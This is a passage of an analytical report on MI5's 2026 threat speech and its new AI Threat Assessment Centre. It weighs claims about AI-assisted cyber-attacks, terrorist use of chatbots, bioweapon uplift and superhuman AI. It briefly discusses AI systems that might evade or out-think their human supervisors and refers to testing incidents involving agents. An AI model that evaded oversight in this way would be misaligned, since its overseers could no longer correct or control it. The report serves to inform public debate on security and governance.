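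Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind gave evidence next. The advance witness list, *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), named Tom Duff Gordon, a policy executive, for OpenAI. The company's witness told MPs that more incidents might come to light, according to *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI was admitting uncertainty rather than making a forecast, and any careful company might decline to promise that it had found every fault in its products. But OpenAI has far better access to its own test records than MI5 or Parliament does, so its inability to give that assurance suggests that outsiders should not treat the published cases as a complete list.

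The published cases don't show how often such things happen either. To work that out, outsiders would need to know how many tests the companies ran without trouble and how many incidents they missed or kept private. The committee's report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, listed the lack of mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in the UK's AI safety arrangements. It noted that voluntary cooperation with AISI does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents.

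## The October 2026 speech: a new assessment centre, bioweapons and AI smarter than people

McCallum gave his next annual threat update at Thames House on 13 October 2026, the same day OpenAI gave evidence to MPs. He announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre (AITAC) inside MI5 and said the misuse of AI he feared most was the development of biological weapons. He also treated AI as a possible danger in itself, because people have no experience of facing anything more intelligent than they are.

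AI was one part of the speech. McCallum said Britain had entered "a new era of national security" and called Russia "aggressor number one", according to CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026). He said MI5 was putting more resources into countering state threats than it had during the Cold War, and that this work was now about as large as its counter-terrorism work.

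A day earlier, the government had announced a "suite of measures" in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Four bodies issued the announcement, including AISI and the NCSC but not MI5.

### The AI Threat Assessment Centre

AITAC draws on experts from AISI, the NCSC and the National Crime Agency, which investigates serious and organised crime. According to Constantin, it is MI5's third centre of this kind, after JTAC and a unit on state threats. Its job is to produce "all-source assessments" that "separate the bluster from the realities", McCallum said (Khanna, 2026, *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head*).

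An all-source assessment is a judgement based on every kind of evidence analysts can get, secret or public. Suppose an informant tells MI5 that an extremist group has found a chatbot that helps it plan attacks. MI5 officers could compare the claim with the group's messages, the National Crime Agency might know whether criminals sell access to the chatbot, and AISI could test it. The analysts might conclude that the group does have the chatbot. But if AISI's test showed that its advice was no better than what anyone could find with a search engine, they would find the informant's report much less alarming.

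JTAC is the obvious model for AITAC. Its analysts come from several agencies and departments, and they set the terrorism threat level without needing ministers' approval. They don't investigate suspects themselves, and AITAC's staff presumably won't either.

But AITAC has a harder job in some respects. It will have to judge some dangers that nobody has yet seen, whereas JTAC's analysts can study decades of attacks and foiled plots. JTAC can also give a single threat level because it is judging one thing, the likelihood of a terrorist attack. A single level for AI would make little sense if it had to cover online fraud, engineered diseases and systems that escape human control.

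When journalists asked how the centre would work, McCallum said it would give the government "a single version of the truth", according to a Politico report cited by Constantin. Without a shared assessment, a department trying to attract AI companies could play down a risk that a department preparing for pandemics exaggerated, and ministers could pick whichever estimate suited them.

If a single version is wrong, every department makes the same mistake, as happened with the false intelligence about Iraqi weapons. AITAC has some protection against this because AISI can test commercial models directly, and a bad test result is hard to dismiss. Telling ministers when the centre's analysts disagree would also help.

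MI5 does not appear to have disclosed AITAC's budget or staff numbers, or whether the centre will publish any of its work. Publication matters most to outsiders, who have reasons to be wary of taking MI5's word and would otherwise learn of the centre's conclusions only through speeches and ministers' statements. The government could publish a good deal without exposing informants, since much of the evidence on what AI models can do isn't secret.

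### Cyber-attacks

McCallum said AI was "supercharging the cybersecurity contest between attackers and defenders", according to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026). He presented this as already happening, and it has the best public evidence of all his claims about misuse.

On 24 November, six weeks after the speech, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, so the rise was already under way when McCallum spoke. The attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026).

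The NCSC's account was also more reassuring than the word "supercharging" suggests. It said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

Many organisations have weak security. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warned that Britain faced AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, and blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving old weaknesses that AI could find and exploit. The NCSC was arguing for more spending on security, so it had a reason to stress the danger. But unlike most official warnings about AI, this one includes a date, so outsiders should have a fair idea by the end of 2028 of whether it was right.

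Hostile states already attack these systems. The NCSC dealt with more than 200 cyber incidents affecting critical infrastructure and the organisations that support it in the year to May 2026, and believed that about 75% were linked to states, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. These figures suggest that AI would help groups that already have the motive and some skill, as well as newcomers, though they don't show how many of the attackers used AI.

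McCallum was right to call it a contest, because defenders can use the same tools to find weaknesses first. But an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, and a hospital trust that learns of a flaw still has to repair it without shutting down the wards.

### Terrorists, drones and propaganda

McCallum said MI5 had "caught terrorists seeking to exploit AI" to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack. A year earlier he had said that would-be terrorists "already try to harness AI". The new claim is a little stronger because it refers to people MI5 has detected.

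As in 2025, he described only attempts, and he reportedly did not say how many cases there were or name any suspects. "Caught" could mean that police arrested these people or only that MI5 noticed what they were doing. If any of them go to trial, the evidence may show what they asked an AI model to do and what they got from it.

What they could have done without AI also matters. Someone who asks a chatbot for the opening hours and entrances of a concert hall has used AI for reconnaissance, but they would have found the same information on the venue's website. MI5 would have a strong reason to investigate that person, because the question reveals an intention, but the question would be poor evidence that AI had made an attack more likely to succeed.

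McCallum added that AI-enabled drones brought "a new twist". AI can help a drone fly with less guidance from a pilot, which might let people carry out some attacks they would otherwise lack the skill for. It is unclear whether MI5 has found terrorists in Britain with such drones. Elsewhere in the speech, McCallum mentioned an attempt to destroy a cargo plane in Germany with a drone carrying explosives, as an example of Russia's campaign against Europe. CNN did not report that the drone used AI.

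McCallum also said AI could produce propaganda tailored to each person. Extremists do use AI to make propaganda. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats* (2026) reports that after the 2024 attack on a concert venue near Moscow, supporters of the so-called Islamic State circulated a video of an AI-generated news presenter in a helmet and combat fatigues. Because the video imitated a television broadcast and gave everyone the same message, it is weaker evidence for McCallum's concern about tailored propaganda.

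Farah Pandith, an expert on extremism at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, welcomed AITAC but thought McCallum had missed much of the problem by understating the role of social media algorithms in drawing young people into extremism. He had referred in passing to "polarizing algorithms" and what they show teenagers in their bedrooms, and had mentioned a thirteen-year-old whom MI5 was investigating. She wanted governments to do far more to understand how children become radicalised, and to develop different ways of protecting different age groups.

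Her criticism is good because propaganda can only influence the people it reaches. A group can use AI to write ten thousand personal messages, but on most social media a recommendation algorithm, usually itself a form of AI, determines who sees them. Ofcom, the communications regulator, regulates social media, and it is not one of the three outside bodies that Constantin names as contributing to AITAC. If AITAC's analysts look only at what chatbots can write, they may overlook the software that spreads it.

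Pandith is less convincing on how much harm the algorithms do. She predicted that algorithms, deepfakes and online echo chambers would increase terrorism and hate crime, and noted that recorded hate crime in England and Wales rose by 7% in the year to March 2026. That rise could have many causes, including events abroad and changes in how often victims report crimes.

### Bioweapons

McCallum was most worried that AI could "change the stakes" on existing or even new bioweapons, though he said this had not yet happened. CNN reported his fear that, unless governments put effective guardrails around AI, it might give "comparatively low sophistication actors" a "capability uplift", meaning extra ability to do harm.

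Filippa Lentzos of King's College London told the Guardian that the more immediate danger came from states and well-resourced groups, because AI "amplifies expertise that is already there" and does not remove the need for it. Constantin summarised her view as being that information is only part of what a bioweapon requires, and that practical know-how, materials, equipment and delivery all remain big barriers.

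Her argument has some historical support. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult whose members included trained scientists, tried to kill people with biological agents in the early 1990s and failed. It turned to nerve gas instead, and killed thirteen people on the Tokyo underground in 1995.

McCallum and Lentzos could both be right. Suppose, for illustration, that a group has a one in ten chance of overcoming each of the five obstacles on Lentzos's list, including the lack of information. Its chance of overcoming all five is one in 100,000. If AI gave it all the information it needed, its chance would rise to one in 10,000. The attack would still be very unlikely, as Lentzos's argument implies, but it would be ten times as likely. That increase would matter a great deal if many groups were trying or if a single success could kill thousands of people. AI might also make some of the other obstacles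 easier to overcome, such as by helping a novice acquire practical know-how.

In AISI's tests, models had become better at answering biology questions but still struggled to design a plasmid from start to finish, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). A plasmid is a small ring of DNA that biologists use in routine laboratory work, so designing one is a reasonable check on whether a model can complete a whole project. The result fits Lentzos's view. A trained biologist could correct the model's mistakes, but a beginner might not notice them. AISI will need to keep repeating the test because models have been improving so quickly in other fields.

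*How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid which country they were in while asking its model Claude to help enhance pathogens or toxins. These cases are more concrete than anything McCallum described, but they are hard to interpret. Hiding a location is suspicious, but a legitimate scientist might do it to use a service that is unavailable in their country. Asking how to make a pathogen more dangerous also suggests that the person already knows some biology, which again fits Lentzos's account better than McCallum's.

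Five is also likely to be an undercount, because Anthropic can see only what people ask its own models. Nobody keeps a comparable record for open models, which people can download and run on their own computers.

Guerra (2026) pointed out in *Newly created viruses are a warning* that scientists had recently shown that AI can be used to produce new viruses. She argued for building layers of defence before AI-enabled bioweapons become "undeniably advanced" or somebody uses one successfully. These layers might include safeguards in AI models, checks by companies that sell synthetic DNA and better monitoring of outbreaks, so that no single measure would have to stop every attempt.

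That approach makes sense because McCallum's and Lentzos's concerns call for somewhat different defences. Guardrails on popular AI models are most useful against the unskilled people McCallum described, who depend on those models. A government with its own laboratories can run its own models without guardrails. Against such an opponent, Britain would have to rely more on intelligence, vaccines and early detection. Restrictions on models can also hinder medical research, which uses the same tools.

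### An actor "smarter than we are"

McCallum then turned from what people might do with AI to the risk from AI itself. He said human history had given people "no experience of facing an actor which is smarter than we are" and is "capable of out-thinking us".

He was more guarded in 2025, when he spoke of "potential future risks" from systems that "may evade" human control. In 2026 he made a more general point about intelligence and called AI an "actor", the word security officials normally use for a hostile state or group. In the reported remark, he did not say that such an AI already existed or when it might arrive.

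He stressed that he was not easily frightened, saying "My adrenaline thresholds are set pretty high" after thirty years in MI5 and "untold thousands" of reported threats, according to Khanna. That experience is a good reason to trust his judgement about a bomb plot, but a weaker one when it comes to superhuman AI, since by his own account nobody has any experience of that.

Computers have beaten the world's best chess players since the 1990s without threatening anyone, because a chess program can only move pieces on a board. An AI agent, by contrast, may be able to write software, send emails and spend money. If it could also out-think the people supervising it, they might not understand its plans well enough to stop it.

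Whether an AI system smarter than people would be an opponent depends on what it was trying to do. One that reliably did what people wanted would be more like a brilliant colleague. AI researchers call the difficulty of building such a system the alignment problem. Greater intelligence makes this problem harder, because people struggle to check work they can't follow, much as a patient can't easily tell whether a surgeon has made the right decision.

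McCallum's reported words do not mention the summer's testing incidents, so he may not have had them in mind. The incidents would also be poor evidence for this claim, because the tests were so badly run that the agents did not need to be smarter than their supervisors.

### MI5's readiness

The writer Dominic Adler was unimpressed by the speech, which he thought "read like the script of a spy movie". His article was headlined *MI5 is woefully underprepared for the next foreign terror threat* (2026).

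Outsiders can't easily tell whether that verdict is fair, because MI5 keeps most of its capabilities secret. But McCallum's figures suggest it may be stretched. He said MI5's state-threat caseload had quadrupled in a decade and that this was not a "temporary blip". Investigators had made more than 50 arrests over plots linked to Iran, and a terrorist attack in Britain remained "highly likely". People who understand both AI and intelligence work are scarce, and AI companies can pay them far more than the government does. If AITAC takes its experts from AISI and the NCSC, those organisations will have fewer people to test models and respond to cyber-attacks.
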